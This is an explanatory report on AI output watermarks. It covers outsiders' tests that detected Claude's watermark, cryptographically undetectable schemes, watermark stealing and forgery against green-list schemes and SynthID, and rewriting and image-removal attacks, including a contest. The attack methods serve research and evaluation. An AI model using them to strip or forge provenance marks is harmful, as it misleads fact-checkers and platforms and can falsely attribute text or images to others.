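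In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried the green-list test on a harder case, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said carries a watermark. Ten versions of the test found no watermark, although the same test readily detected SynthID-Text in a small open model.

One possible cause is SynthID-Text's rule of leaving out the watermark when the same few tokens repeat. The published code checks for repeats only within the model's own answer. If a provider's software also checks the user's prompt, "3333" has already appeared by the time the model copies it, so the fruit that follows is not watermarked. When Desyatirikov made only this change to the open model's software, the test found nothing, even though the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its software works this way.

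Changing the question caused new problems. When Desyatirikov asked for "twelve copies" of a digit instead of printing them in the prompt, the test wrongly detected a watermark in the unmarked open model, because naming a digit made the model more likely to choose certain fruits. A question with a two-line answer worked on the open model but led the test to wrongly detect a watermark in an unmarked Claude model.

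The final version showed a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits. The model had to write it without the spaces and then choose from plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Only the last digit changed from one number to the next. The average share of the fruit Fable chose most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two Claude models not yet listed as marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

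Desyatirikov still had to call the result inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others, which could have distorted the pattern. The size of the effect didn't prove there was a watermark either, because an open model without one varied by 59 points on the same question.

The best evidence came two months later, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked too. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and its preferences followed the digits much as Fable's did (a correlation of 0.86). A quirk of Fable cannot explain why another model acquired the same pattern after Anthropic said it had watermarked that model. Two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also showed the pattern. Haiku 4.5 did not, and Desyatirikov could not explain why.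 Sonnet 5's main score also fell just short of the threshold set beforehand. Even so, the watermark is the most likely explanation.

The audit therefore suggests that outsiders can detect the watermark in some Claude models, but Anthropic's disclosures helped a lot. The company had named the scheme and published a list of marked models, so Desyatirikov knew what to look for and could compare the same model before and after the watermark was added. To detect a covert watermark, an outsider would need suitable answers saved from before the change, and would then have to rule out every other update to the model.

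Collecting more answers does not always make a watermark detectable. When Desyatirikov weakened SynthID-Text in the open model to a single tournament round, the test found it in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers per combination. With two rounds, ten answers per combination were always enough. The test compares the watermark's effect with the natural variation between sentences, and more answers do not reduce that variation.

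A positive test also doesn't identify who added the mark. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a scheme for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The company requests several versions of each passage, scores them with its own key and returns the highest-scoring one. A watermark in a chatbot's answers could therefore come from the company that runs the chatbot, without the model developer's knowledge.

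### Watermarks that no efficient test can find

All these tests depend on a regularity that returns when the outsider asks the right question. Cryptographers have shown that a watermark need not have one. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, imagine an outsider's program, *D*, that can put any questions it likes to two systems. The first is the unmarked model. The second is either the same model again or a version with a watermark, *Wat*, and *D* outputs 1 or 0 as its guess. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient *D*,

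*| Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat) = 1] | ≤ negl(λ)*.

Here λ can be thought of as the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ, so the program's guesses are almost the same whether or not there is a watermark.

Many text schemes have a weaker guarantee. They preserve the model's probabilities only within a single answer, or only as long as no two answers contain the same short run of words. An outsider can break that condition by making the model write "3333" thousands of times.

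Christ and colleagues' scheme avoids this by starting each answer without a watermark. The software keeps a running total of how surprising the words are. Choosing one of four equally likely words adds two bits of surprise, and a word that was certain adds none. Once the total is high enough, the software combines the opening of the answer with the secret key and uses the result to watermark the rest.

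Suppose the software waits for 128 bits of surprise before it starts watermarking. Any particular opening that reaches this total had a chance of at most one in 2¹²⁸, so even a billion answers to the same question would almost certainly all have different openings. Each opening leads to a different pattern, so the outsider can't reveal the watermark by averaging the answers. If the outsider instead forces the model to repeat itself, the answers contain too little surprise to turn the watermark on (at most two bits for the fruit question).

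The different patterns must also look unrelated to anyone without the key. This part of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The guarantee ends if the key becomes public, because anyone can then run the detector.

Christ and colleagues proved that no undetectable scheme can mark answers with little surprise in them, because such answers come up so often that an outsider would notice any change in their frequency. Short or predictable texts therefore have to go unmarked. Gloaguen and colleagues also considered the scheme impractical so far, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tried a compromise, adding an older watermark only where the preceding words were surprising enough. This made the watermark harder for outsiders to find but also weakened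 the signal for the owner's detector.

In late 2025, there was still a gap between watermarks proven to be undetectable and those practical to use. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presented a practical scheme and another that was provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, but the second was only a theoretical construction.

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) came closer to a working system for pictures. Many image models start from a long list of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. On average, half of these numbers are positive and half are negative. The scheme leaves their sizes random but chooses their signs with a secret code. As with the DocuColor's parity dots, certain groups of positions must satisfy a parity rule, but only the owner knows the groups. The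 code breaks some of the rules at random, because otherwise an outsider with enough examples could work out the groups with ordinary algebra. To read the mark, the detector runs the image model backwards, estimates the original signs and checks whether they follow the rules unusually often.

Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell watermarked pictures from unmarked ones. It quickly learned to recognise every watermark they tested except their own. Their security proof is stronger evidence of undetectability than the classifier's failure, but it does not fully cover the version they tested, because they used settings outside the proof's range to keep the scheme workable. They warn against using that version where undetectability is critical. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the scheme as "provably undetectable under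 standard assumptions", which is true of the mathematical design but overstates what was proved about the tested version.

No deployed system is known to meet the definition of undetectability. SynthID-Text does not, because its token preferences depend on only a few tokens, which a prompt can fix. Anthropic calls the pattern in Claude's text "undetectable to the reader", a much weaker property. SynthID-Image is added to a finished picture, and Gunn and colleagues point out that marks of this type cannot be undetectable without extra assumptions, since anyone who has the original can tell that the marked copy differs. Outsiders rarely have the original, so this does not show that they can spot the mark in practice. No one can rule out that some provider secretly uses an undetectable scheme, because tests of its output would find nothing.

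### Odd spaces and look-alike letters

Marks made of special characters are much easier to find. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several spaces that look alike, letters from different alphabets that look the same, and characters with no width. The choice between them can encode a hidden message. Readers see nothing unusual, but a simple program that lists the character numbers, the nearest equivalent to EFF's blue torch, reveals every substitution in a single text.

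AI models can detect such marks too. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) used ten methods to hide the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text and asked six models whether it contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified all ten marked versions and the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only one, a method that replaces ordinary spaces with similar ones. Because the experiment included only one unmarked text, it provides little evidence of how often the models would raise a false alarm.

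Reading the message was harder. When Hellmeier told the models which method he had used, none recovered the whole message. When he also gave them the program's source code, GPT-5 recovered it for five of the ten methods and Gemini 2.5 Pro for several. As with the printer codes, finding the mark took much less knowledge than decoding it. The difference may be smaller today, because these models date from 2025 and Hellmeier expected later ones to improve. He also left out the encryption that some of the methods offer, so the source code might not be enough to read a real message.

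Unusual characters are not always a watermark. In April 2025 Rumi, an education technology company, reported that longer answers from OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini contained narrow no-break spaces, which look almost like ordinary spaces, and thought they might be a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were not a watermark but a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers.

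Anyone could check that the characters were there, but if OpenAI's explanation is right, nobody had put them there as a signal. EFF had faced the same problem with badly adjusted printers that scattered yellow toner, and Desyatirikov faced it with an unmarked model that preferred certain fruits after certain digits. The odd spaces would make a poor watermark, since anyone could delete them with find-and-replace, but they could still have been deliberate. Outsiders could not confirm OpenAI's account. In a discussion of Claude's watermark, *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that users who cannot check a company's assurances will reasonably assume the worst.

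## Can outsiders learn an AI watermark from samples, and forge it?

Noticing a watermark takes much less knowledge than forging one. Desyatirikov found that some Claude models favoured certain fruits after certain digits, but a forger would need to know thousands of such preferences to write a whole page that the owner's detector accepts. Unlike the DocuColor dots, most AI watermarks use a key, so an outsider has to work out the key's effects from samples.

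### Why repetition gives a mark away

A static mark is the easiest to learn. Imagine a scheme that makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, with the same pattern in every picture. Measure each pixel's brightness as the difference from its average in unmarked pictures, and let the mark add either +1 or −1. The content varies much more, with a standard deviation of 20. At one pixel of picture *i*, an outsider sees

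*yᵢ = w + cᵢ*,

where *w* is the mark and *cᵢ* is the content. A single picture reveals almost nothing about *w*, because a change of 1 is lost among variations of 20. But the average of *N* pictures is

*w + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N*.

When an outsider averages *N* pictures, the mark keeps its full strength because it is the same in each one. The content mostly cancels out, since a pixel that is unusually bright in one picture is unusually dark in another. The remaining content has a typical size of 20/√*N*, which is the error in the outsider's estimate of the mark.

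| Pictures averaged | Typical error | Chance of guessing correctly whether the mark brightens or darkens a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 52% |
| 100 | 2 | 69% |
| 400 | 1 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | Over 99.9999% |

The last column assumes that the content follows a bell curve. The error is as large as the mark at 400 pictures and a fifth as large at 10,000. These figures follow the rule that Cayre and colleagues found for the squared error, which here is 400/*N*.

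A forger may not need 10,000 pictures. With 400, the forger gets about five pixels in six right. A detector that adds up the evidence from all of a picture's hundreds of thousands of pixels could well accept such an imperfect copy.

*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports tests on twelve methods of watermarking images. Averaging a collection of marked images exposed the pattern in schemes that ignore the picture's content, even when the collection contained several different patterns. For some of these schemes, adding the recovered pattern to clean images also forged the watermark. The paper recommends watermarks that adapt to the picture's content.

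### Marks that change

Now suppose the key and the content together determine whether a pixel gets +1 or −1, so the sign changes unpredictably from one picture to the next. Averaging then shrinks the mark along with the content. After *N* pictures, the mark's typical size in the average is 1/√*N*, and the content's is 20 times that. At 10,000 pictures, the mark is about 0.01 and the content about 0.2. Adding more pictures doesn't change this ratio, so the mark never stands out in the average.

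This protection fails if part of the mark stays the same. A neural network that learns to mark pictures may give them all a faint common pattern, even if its designers tried to prevent this. Averaging would recover only that pattern, and would need more pictures to do so. If the pattern had a strength of 0.25, the averaging error would fall to that level after 6,400 pictures instead of 400.

A mark that depends on the content also repeats whenever the content it depends on repeats. In a green-list scheme where each list depends only on the preceding word, the list changes from word to word, but the list after "the" is the same in every text. An outsider who examines only the words that follow "the" is therefore studying a static mark.

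The number of samples this takes depends on the number of different lists. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a scheme that uses one preceding token has at most 50,000 lists. Three preceding tokens have 125 trillion possible combinations, and four have more than six billion billion. Most of these never occur in any collection of text, but common phrases recur, so an outsider can learn something about the lists used most often.

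The undetectable schemes of Christ and colleagues rule out learning the pattern from samples. An outsider who learned it could tell marked text from unmarked text, which Christ and colleagues proved no efficient program can do.

### The ETH Zurich study of 2024

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, automated this kind of learning for text in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). In "watermark stealing", an attacker builds an approximate model of a watermark's rules from a chatbot's answers, without obtaining the key. If a word follows a given phrase much more often in marked answers than in ordinary text, it is probably on the green list for that phrase. A large collection of answers yields many such guesses.

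The study followed Kerckhoffs's rule by assuming that the attacker knew the model had a watermark and how the scheme worked, but not the key. In the main tests, the attacker had only black-box access to the marked model, with no access to the detector or to unmarked answers from the same model. The attacker also had another language model to write with, which is easy to get because many are free to download.

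The samples were 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, which would have cost $42 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices for ChatGPT. In one series of tests, about 10,000 answers worked nearly as well.

The group tested five green-list schemes on Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which were small even then. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10 and the detector, set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand, identified it as watermarked. A removal counted only if the rewritten text kept the original meaning and the detector missed the watermark.

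| Scheme | What determines the green list, besides the key | Successful forgeries | Removal by ordinary paraphrasing | Removal with stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, so there is one list for all text | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| KGW-Hard | One preceding token | 89–97% | Not tested | Not tested |
| KGW-Soft | One preceding token | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| KGW2-SelfHash | Three preceding tokens and the candidate word | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
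| KGW2-Sum | Three preceding tokens | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The schemes whose names begin with KGW are Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method and later variants of it. The ranges cover two models and two sets of prompts.

KGW2-SelfHash was the main target because its designers had recommended it and other researchers had thought it safe from forgery. Its formula takes in several tokens, but one of them, together with the candidate word, determines the result, so a forger has far fewer patterns to learn than the number of three-token combinations suggests. KGW2-Sum adds up the contributions of all three preceding tokens and was the hardest to forge.

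Someone who learns a watermark can use that knowledge to remove it as well as forge it. Jovanović and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing almost never removed the SelfHash mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens, but paraphrasing that avoided the words on the stolen lists usually did. Designers had expected that using more preceding tokens would make a mark harder to forge but easier to remove. KGW2-Sum fits that description, but the team found that schemes that gave up some protection against forgery did not get lasting protection against removal in return.

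Forgery might harm both AI developers and human writers. In one test, the larger Llama model refused every one of a set of harmful requests. The attacker's own model answered most of them with the forged mark, so the answers appeared to come from the model that had refused. In another test, the attacker tried to add the mark to existing unmarked texts by rewording them, and at least 74% of the attempts succeeded. A forger could therefore make a person's writing look like a chatbot's, but only by changing some of the wording.

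MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) noted that researchers outside the Zurich team, including Soheil Feizi at the University of Maryland, had also found watermarks vulnerable to forgery. The results concerned research schemes, and Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company using a text watermark at the time. They remained optimistic that better watermarks were possible.

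### How SynthID-Text and other newer schemes fared

Google released the code for SynthID-Text later that year, and the Zurich group tried the same attack on it. Only 4% of the forgeries succeeded, according to Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They worked out why by starting with a green-list scheme and adding SynthID-Text's features one at a time:

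| Scheme | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Simple green-list scheme | 82% |
| The same, with a longer run of preceding tokens | 15% |
| With tournaments added | 9% |
| With the mark left out when a phrase repeats (the full SynthID-Text) | 4% |

The longer run of tokens made the biggest difference, as expected from the number of combinations. The tournaments probably helped because the attack relies on a scheme favouring all green words equally, which SynthID-Text does not do. Leaving out the watermark after repeated phrases helped because the samples then contained less of it to learn.

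The success rate rose to 15% with 90,000 answers instead of 30,000. The group concluded that forgery might still be possible but would cost much more. But at the prices used in the earlier study, 90,000 answers would cost about $126, which would hardly deter someone who wants to damage a company's reputation. Collecting the answers was probably harder than paying for them, because Google used the watermark only in the Gemini app and website. This obstacle may matter less for Claude, since *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 marks all the text it generates.

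The choice of detector also affects how often forgeries succeed. Google published one that is trained on watermarked answers from the model it has to recognise, so it partly checks whether the text resembles that model's writing. A forger usually writes with a different model. This detector cut the success rate of the stronger attack from 15% to 5%.

Even successful forgeries may be recognisable. Jovanović and colleagues ran a further test on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text and, given enough text, could usually distinguish the forgeries from genuine output. This is probably because a forger has learned the preferences only for combinations in the samples, while the genuine software has them for every combination. The forged mark would then be weaker in phrases that the samples didn't cover.

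These results apply to an attack designed for other schemes, and the group asked whether one tailored to SynthID-Text would do better. It also left open whether a forger could succeed through distillation, which means training a model on marked text until the model picks up the mark. *DITTO* (2025) reports that distillation was highly effective against SynthID-Text. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes an attack that needs relatively few samples and is meant to work even on schemes that preserve the model's word probabilities. The 4% figure is therefore a result for one attack and one number of samples, and forgers may be able to do better.

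*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) proves that SynthID-Text's averaging detector is inherently vulnerable to added tournament rounds, and reports a black-box attack that defeats the detector.

*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) presents a more flexible, adaptive way to learn a watermark from samples and steal it, using 10,000 marked texts. When this method guided a paraphraser, the detector found 3% or less of the marks in several tests, at a false positive rate of 1%.

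Some designers have responded by tying the mark to a passage's meaning instead of to particular words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests such a scheme with 200 texts forged by the Zurich method, but cautions that the result is evidence about that attack only. An attacker who knew about the scheme would try to learn how it represents meaning, which the test did not cover. The same caution applies to the low forgery rate that the Zurich group first found for SynthID-Text.

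All of these experiments used models that the researchers ran themselves. No one appears to have published a success rate for forging the text watermark in Gemini or Claude, whose exact settings outsiders don't know. Those settings could make forgery harder or easier than it was with the public code.

A forger can also succeed without learning anything about the mark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) distinguishes stealing from "piggyback" forgery, in which someone changes the meaning of a genuinely marked text, for example by inserting a "not". Making the key harder to learn does not prevent this.

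### Did someone reverse-engineer SynthID's picture watermark?

In April 2026, a software developer known as Aloshdenny published code and an article about Google's image watermark, claiming to have reverse-engineered it from about 200 Gemini-generated images without neural networks or inside access. The developer also claimed to be able to strip the watermark from generated images or add it to others. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026), published in The Verge, gave the short answer "Kind of, but not really."

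Aloshdenny's own account was more modest than the headline claim. The developer called SynthID "genuinely good engineering" and admitted failing to remove the mark entirely, managing at best to "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". Aloshdenny also thought Google had never meant the watermark to be unbreakable, only to make misuse too much trouble for most people.

Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it.

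Programmers who examined the project raised the more basic objection that it judged its success with its own detector instead of Google's. If Aloshdenny had misunderstood the mark, the tool and the detector would share the mistake, and the tool could appear to remove a watermark that Google's detector would still find. One critic also noted that the project gave a 90% detection rate without explaining how it was measured. EFF had a much better check when it decoded the printer dots, because people had sent in their printers' serial numbers.

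The developer makes three claims, which are not equally well supported. It is plausible that SynthID leaves some regularity across many pictures, since Google's precautions in training may have reduced a common pattern without eliminating it. It is possible that the tool can weaken the mark enough to fool Google's detector for some pictures, and Khan's denial, which uses the word "systematically", doesn't rule this out. The claim that the tool can add a convincing mark to an ordinary photograph has the least support. Google didn't address forgery in the statement that The Verge printed, and a pattern good enough to disrupt a mark may be much too crude to imitate one.

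The dispute did not destroy SynthID's reputation. At the end of July, Ars Technica still ran the headline *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). According to the article, Google had announced that spring that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion AI images and videos, so outsiders will not run short of samples.

Research on other picture watermarks suggests that a forger may not need many marked pictures. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents a way to forge a mark from a single marked picture, without access to the detector or prior information about the mark. *SemBind* (2026) describes such single-picture forgeries as much more powerful than averaging, at least against marks built into the random numbers from which a model makes a picture. It proposes tying the mark to what the picture shows, so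 that a mark taken from a picture of a cat would fail on a picture of a politician.

### What a positive result is worth

Forgery changes what a detector's "yes" means. Consider how strongly a positive result favours the explanation that the marked system made a text over the explanation that it did not. Suppose the detector finds every genuine mark. Let *f* be its false positive rate, *q* the share of texts from elsewhere on which someone has tried to forge the mark, and *s* the forgers' success rate. A positive result is then

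*1 / ((1 − q)f + qs)*

times as likely for a text from the marked system as for one from elsewhere. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

| Share of other texts with an attempted forgery | If 4% of forgeries succeed | If 80% of forgeries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 1% | About 720 times | About 110 times |
| 50% | About 49 times | About 2.5 times |

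Lowering the false positive rate hardly helps in the bottom row, because almost all the wrong results there come from forgers, not chance. The strength of a positive result depends on how likely it is that somebody had a reason to plant the mark. For an ordinary holiday picture that likelihood is close to zero, so a positive result remains strong evidence. It is much weaker evidence in the disputes where people most want to rely on a watermark, such as those over a vile message that would embarrass an AI company or a damaging photograph that its subject would like people to dismiss as fake.

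*MarkSec* (2026), a comparison of attacks on text watermarks, treats forgery as a separate danger from removal because removal lets AI output pass as something else, while forgery creates false evidence against someone. A company can say in advance that failing to find a watermark proves nothing, but if it said the same about finding one, the watermark would be pointless.

Fact-checkers already rely on detected watermarks to identify AI images. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how a SynthID mark helped to expose a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. Two months later, *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, took a SynthID mark as showing that a picture of the home secretary was made with OpenAI's tools.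 Neither case shows any sign of forgery. To produce the same result falsely, a forger would have had to add the mark to a genuine photograph.

Mistakes by Google's detector suggest what a successful forgery would do. Google opened the detector to users worldwide on 7 October 2026 and said it would soon recognise pictures from Apple's models (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that the tool was faulty, not that the watermarks were forged. A forged watermark would have had the same effect on the politicians, because the result of an apparently authoritative test would have contradicted them.

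Faulty detection also makes forgeries harder to recognise. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about the same White House picture. Gemini first reported that it carried signs of Google's AI and later that it did not. In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) found that Gemini seemed to mix up SynthID results within the same chat, which produced both false positives and missed marks. When a real photograph tests positive, its owner cannot tell whether the detector failed, the chatbot garbled the result or somebody planted a mark.

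The possibility of forgery also helps people who did use AI. Someone caught passing off a chatbot's text as their own can say that an enemy added the watermark and point to the published attacks. The excuse only requires enough doubt about whether a working forgery tool exists. Aloshdenny's project may have created some of that doubt even if Google is right about it.

A provider can answer such an excuse with its own records. If Google still has a fingerprint of the picture, or a company can match a text exactly to a stored answer, the watermark is no longer the only evidence. But the provider must have kept the record, and outsiders have to take its word for the match. For text, *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that a wrongly accused person can challenge a result only through the tools of the company that produced it.

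The same paper describes schemes that would reduce this dependence. Anyone could check a mark with a public key, but only the holder of the private key could make one, as with the signatures on C2PA labels. Publishing the detector would then not reveal the key needed to make marks. These schemes would still not prevent piggyback forgery.

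## Can an AI watermark be removed without being decoded?

To mask a printer's dots, a person has to know where they can appear, and even then the original dots stay on the paper. An AI watermark is in the words or pixels of the content, so another model can remove it by rewriting the text or redrawing the picture, without any information about the watermark.

The second model may add a watermark of its own, just as a colour laser printer adds its own dots when it prints a cleaned scan. But many models are free to download, and whoever runs one decides whether to watermark its output.

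### The impossibility result

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, "strong" watermarks are impossible, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as small edits.

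The result depends on what counts as success. The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the marked answer. If the prompt asked for an essay, any unmarked essay that would get the same grade will do. Write *Q(x, y)* for the quality of *y* as an answer to the prompt *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker starts with a marked answer *y* and succeeds by producing a *y′* for which

*Detect(x, y′) = false* and *Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)*.

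The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. The attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the answers.

The second assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes that each have a reasonable chance of preserving the answer's quality. Many can fail, because the attacker can discard any that make the answer worse. But a feasible number of these changes must be able to turn any good answer into any other without producing a bad one along the way.

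If both assumptions hold, the attacker can wander at random among the good answers until the text no longer depends on where it started. The toy watermark from the beginning of this report, in which a key chooses between two words at each of twenty places, shows why that removes the mark. Suppose someone repeatedly picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. After *t* tosses, the expected number of words that match the key is

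*10 + 10 × (19/20)ᵗ*.

This falls from 20 to about 13.6 after twenty tosses and to about 10.1 after a hundred, almost exactly what chance would produce. The detector will then flag the paragraph about as rarely as it flags unmarked text, even though the person tossing the coin never learned which words the key had chosen.

The general proof works the same way. The key plays no part in the random changes, so after enough of them the answer is almost independent of the key. The detector should then treat it like any other text written without the key, which it rarely flags because its false positive rate is low. If *f* is that rate and *d* measures how much the final answer still depends on the starting point, the chance that the detector finds no mark is at least

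*(1 − f)(1 − d)*.

If *f* is one in a thousand and *d* is one in a hundred, this is about 98.9%. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half as much, because it applies the second assumption only to answers of at least median quality, and the marked answer may be below the median. A stronger assumption brings the guarantee most of the way up to 98.9%.

Making the detector more sensitive does not solve the problem, because a detector that flagged the answers at the end of the random walk would also flag many texts that never had a watermark. Choosing prompts with only one good answer does not help either, because the model could not watermark that answer.

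Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a small Llama model with three text watermarks. For the green-list scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts, with an average rating of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model that made the changes was much too weak to have written the texts itself, so the attack did more than replace one model's work with another's. Zhang and colleagues had similar early results with two image watermarks.

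### Do the assumptions hold?

The main reply accepts the proof but disputes that real attackers can meet its conditions. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, first tested whether repeated changes to a text make its original unrecognizable. They took two answers to the same prompt, changed one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. Over 4,555 tests, the first model they asked was right 98.8% of the time, and stronger models identified the correct source in all the remaining cases.

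This shows that the texts had not moved as far from the originals as the proof requires, but the watermarks may still have been removed, because a story can keep its plot and characters while losing the pattern in its choice of words. In the same experiments, repeated changes to whole sentences removed one scheme's mark from 75% of texts, although their origins were still recognisable. Meeting the proof's condition is enough to remove a mark, but an attacker may succeed without meeting it.

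The objection about quality is more serious. Harel-Canada and colleagues asked people to compare changed texts with the originals, then tested how well automated judges agreed with the human judgments. The best scored about 77%. Over hundreds of changes, an unreliable judge either lets many small defects through or rejects so many good changes that the attack makes little progress.

It may also be impossible to turn some good answers into others through small changes without losing quality along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*. The versions in the middle would probably be a muddle, so an attacker who insisted on good quality at every step could not do it. This is less of a problem for an attacker who tolerates a few bad drafts, and most attackers don't need to change the text that much.

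Stronger models weaken these objections. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could become good enough judges to sustain an attack, and they used models from early 2025 or before. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that progress would favour the attacker. They also imagined giving a very capable model a prompt so exacting that only one good answer would satisfy it, leaving no room for a watermark, although the models of 2023 could not have done this.

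Better free models also make removal less necessary, because someone who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one can use it to write the essay. The attack matters most when the marked model is clearly better than anything the attacker can run.

### How often rewriting removes a text watermark

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured removal with three schemes, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists. They set the detectors to wrongly flag about 2% of unmarked texts. Ten volunteers then compared a sample of the successfully cleaned texts with the originals. The table gives averages over the three schemes for four of the seven ways of changing a text:

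| What the program repeatedly changed | Marks still detected | Marks removed without loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 74% | 2% |
| Short phrases | 76% | 11% |
| Sentences | 50% | 25% |
| The whole document | 55% | 17% |

Across all seven methods, the attacks removed 26% of the marks, or about 10% after the researchers excluded texts that the volunteers thought were worse. Single-word changes damaged quality the most, probably because a replacement that fits its own sentence can clash with the rest of the text.

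Judging by the first row, light editing rarely removes a watermark from a text of several hundred words. The detectors still found about three quarters of the marks when the program could attempt up to 1,000 word changes, far more than a person correcting a draft would make. A watermark in a short paragraph survives many fewer changes, as the toy example showed.

The results for paraphrasing vary more. Two other methods of rewriting the whole document removed only 8% and 21% of the marks on average. Jovanović and colleagues found even wider differences between schemes in an earlier study. A single survival rate for paraphrasing therefore means little unless the scheme, the paraphraser and the length of the text are also given.

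Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test translation, which should damage a watermark more than the attacks they tried. If an unmarked model translates a text into another language, almost none of the original words remain, so a detector that scores word choices has almost nothing to score. Translating it back would restore some of the words, but probably few of the exact sequences that SynthID-Text's scores depend on. A watermark tied to the text's meaning might survive translation better.

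Some commentators consider text watermarks much weaker than these figures suggest. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a *Nature* editorial that called it "comparatively easy for a determined individual to remove a watermark". The blogger Sean Goedecke makes a stronger claim in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), mainly on the grounds that text has so little room for a hidden mark.

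The disagreement is partly about what counts as removal. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested automatic attacks and required the result to be as good as the original. A student who rewrites an essay by hand, or who accepts a slightly worse one, has an easier task. They reported no figures for Gemini or Claude, and the tools said to strip the watermark from Claude's text are unverified.

Removing a watermark can take long enough to deter some people. One of the whole-document methods took 213 seconds per step, so a full run of 100 steps on a single text would last almost six hours. A single paraphrase is much faster, but the person usually cannot tell whether it worked without access to the detector. If the attackers in these experiments could have watched the detector's score and stopped at its lowest point, they would have removed 36% of the marks instead of 26%.

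Zhang and colleagues agree that weak watermarks are still useful against people who make little effort to remove them. Their theorem shows that no watermark can stop a determined attacker, but not how many users would try that hard.

### Removing marks from pictures

Deliberate removal has worked better on pictures. In 2024, 298 teams entered a contest hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to remove invisible watermarks. According to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, the top five teams in each of the contest's two tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping the quality high.

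The NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge had two tracks, and contestants knew which schemes had marked the pictures in only one of them. The same team won both. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detectors still found 3.7% of the marks when the team knew the schemes and 4.3% when it did not, a difference of about two pictures out of the 300 in each track. The team also damaged the pictures slightly less when it did not know the schemes.

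The experiment does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the marks in one track may have been harder to remove than those in the other. The secrecy was also incomplete. Many pictures contained traces that let the team sort them into groups and treat each group differently, and contestants could submit up to five attempts a day in each track and see their scores. An attacker without access to a detector could not get that feedback.

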